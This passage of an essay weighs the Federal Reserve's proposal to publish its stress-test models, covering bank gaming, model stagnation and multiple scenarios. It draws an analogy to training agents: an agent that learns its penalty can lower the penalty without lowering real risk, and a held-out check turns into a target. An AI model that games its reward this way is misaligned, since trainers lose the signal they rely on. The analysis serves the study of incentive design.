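Scrutiny could also improve the models, and the Bank Policy Institute gives reasons to think they need improving. The 2020 test projected trading losses of $87 billion, but banks earned more than $40 billion from trading in the first half of that year, when markets did crash. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Federal Reserve intervened on a huge scale and a stress test should cover crises that turn out worse. Still, the gap is large enough to need explaining, and outsiders can do little to explain it while the model is secret.

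The institute also notes that banks' own models usually predict smaller losses than the Federal Reserve's. It considers the banks' models sound because banks use them to manage real risk. The studies of internal models weaken this argument, because the German banks seem to have priced in risks that their official estimates left out.

There is better evidence that banks' capital requirements vary arbitrarily. In 2023 the requirements of two banks rose by more than 4 percentage points, apparently because the Federal Reserve had changed how it models revenue. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) projected a fall in capital of 1.8 percentage points, smaller than the year before, and attributed part of the difference to unintended volatility in its models. Banks hold extra capital in case of such surprises, which makes their loans more expensive. If a learning agent's penalty jumps because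 the trainer changed the model, the jump is noise, because nothing the agent did caused it.

### The case against

In *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models Used* (2019), the Federal Reserve accepted that outside comments could improve its stress-test models, but warned that full disclosure would let banks change their results without changing their risks. It chose to publish more detail, including estimated losses on hypothetical loan portfolios, but not the complete models.

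It also worried that banks would become more alike. If the models underestimate the losses on one kind of asset, every bank has a reason to buy it, and a shock to that asset then affects them all. Banks might also copy the official models instead of developing their own, and all miss the same risks. In both cases, the test would push banks to act alike, as the shared limits that cause endogenous risk do.

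Barr makes these points too, and he expects banks to use short-lived hedges that reduce losses in the test but that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. He also fears that the models will stagnate, because every material change now has to go through public comment while banks keep inventing new products. His final objection is that the Federal Reserve can't make the models secret again once it has published them.

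Comments may also push the models in one direction. Suppose the models overstate losses by 1 percentage point on half of all loans and understate them by 1 point on the other half, so they are right on average. Banks will object to the overstated half. If the Federal Reserve corrects only that half, the models will understate losses by 0.5 points on average, even though every correction was an improvement. The requests in the industry letter partly fit this pattern. Those to stop counting some losses twice and to recognise more hedges and guarantees would usually lower projected losses, while the request for finer loan categories could raise or lower them.

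The proposal came with changes to the models. Barr calculates that the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected a new revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model relies on banks' own estimates of income and expenses, which gives them a reason to report optimistic figures, just as they have when they report their own risk.

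The Bank Policy Institute and Barr both expect banks to hold less capital above the requirement once they can predict it, which the Institute counts as a saving and Barr as a loss of safety. *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'* (Hintze, 2026) reports that S&P Global expects no material harm as long as the tests do not get weaker.

### What has happened and what people predict

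Most of the claims about gaming the stress test are predictions. Barr notes that the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but didn't try to estimate by how much. The first capital buffers that use the published models are not due until 2027, so nobody can have observed how banks respond to the models.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, describes one clear case of gaming from before the reform. It writes that some banks responded to the global market shock by buying broad hedges that would pay off in the kind of scenario the Federal Reserve used each year. The Federal Reserve then restricted such hedges. The admission is credible because it goes against the institute's own argument. The institute gives no amounts, and the case supports its reply as well as Barr's warning, since supervisors noticed the hedges and stopped them. The Federal Reserve also picks a different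 date for the market shock each year and doesn't announce it in advance, to discourage window dressing.

The best-known precedent for a published stress test stagnating is the one for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which their regulator had to publish before the financial crisis. Barr (2025) writes in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* that the regulator's comment process took more than five years and the models then never changed, so the test missed the growing danger. The Bank Policy Institute replies that the study behind this account blames poor management and names the burden of disclosure only as a potential reason. Nobody disputes that the models were out of date, so the case shows that a published test can stagnate, but it does not establish that publication was the cause.

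Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, already sees stagnation in the new system and cites the decision to freeze the buffers at old levels as evidence. The freeze left requirements out of date for a year, but it may be a one-time effect of changing systems. The time it takes to make the first urgent change to a model will be better evidence of whether the system is stagnating.

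The argument from consistency is stronger than the argument from either precedent. Most capital rules, including the fixed risk weights, have always been public, and regulators have not considered gaming a fatal flaw in them. The Bank Policy Institute asks why the stress test should be different. But it also says that banks adjust their balance sheets to those public rules wherever the rules bind, which suggests that gaming does occur and regulators tolerate it.

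Some of the test's weaknesses are visible without the detailed models. The Levy Economics Institute argues that the test counts the income banks earn from high interest rates but not the full fall in the value of their long-term assets, and that its scenarios assume rates fall in a recession. The projected fall in capital shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, mainly because projected revenues rose. A bank with many long-term bonds could therefore look safe in the test and still be in trouble in a recession with high rates.

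### A signal that agents can predict

A learner needs to predict how its actions change its penalty, but an agent that can predict this exactly can also find actions that lower the penalty without changing the risk. Keeping the formula secret protects a regulator to some extent, because a bank sees only one result a year. It protects a trainer much less, because an agent may receive thousands of penalties during training and can use them to find the formula's weak points without seeing it.

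Unpredictable scenarios work better than secret formulas. Suppose ten possible crises are equally likely, and an agent would lose 10 in any of them. It can give up 1 to eliminate its loss in one particular crisis, or give up 3 to halve its loss in all ten. The penalty equals its loss in the crisis the trainer tests.

| Action | Cost | Penalty saved if the agent knows the crisis | Average penalty saved if the trainer draws one at random |
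|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge against one crisis | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Halve all losses | 3 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that knows the crisis in advance gains 9 from the hedge and only 2 from real safety. If the trainer draws the crisis at random, the agent gains nothing from the hedge but still gains 2 from real safety. It can still learn, because it only needs to predict the average effect of its actions, which stays the same from draw to draw.

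Drawing one crisis a year would make a bank's requirement jump around for no good reason. Averaging the losses over all ten crises avoids this and leaves the incentives as they are in the last column. Using several scenarios may be the most promising part of the dispute, because people on both sides like the idea. The Bank Policy Institute says it has asked for them since 2018, and Barr wants several that test a range of risks. The new rule takes only a small step toward this. When only the larger of the losses from two market shocks counts, hedging against one shock saves nothing, but a bank that knows both shocks can hedge against both for 2 and still save 10.

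Averaging stress-test results over two years delays the signal. A bank that lowers its projected loss by 1 percentage point gets half the benefit in the first year and the rest in the second. The Levy Economics Institute warns that the delay also applies when risk rises. If the projected fall in capital went from 1.6 to 3 percentage points, the first average would be only 2.3. A trainer who wants less noise would do better to average over more scenarios in the same round.

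More scenarios don't help if the model underestimates an asset's losses in all of them. Barr's alternative is to stop using the stress test to set capital, raise the ordinary requirements to compensate, and keep the test as a flexible way to look for hidden risks. Banks would then have less reason to game it. The Bank Policy Institute objects to a similar plan by Daniel Tarullo, who ran the early stress tests. It argues that supervisors would use the results to issue orders to individual banks at their own discretion, with even less openness than before.

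A trainer can follow Barr's plan without the legal problem by keeping one simulator out of the reward and using it only to check whether risk falls along with the penalty. But if the trainer keeps discarding policies that fail the check and retraining until one passes, the check gradually becomes another target, because the trainer is selecting for policies that do well in that simulator.
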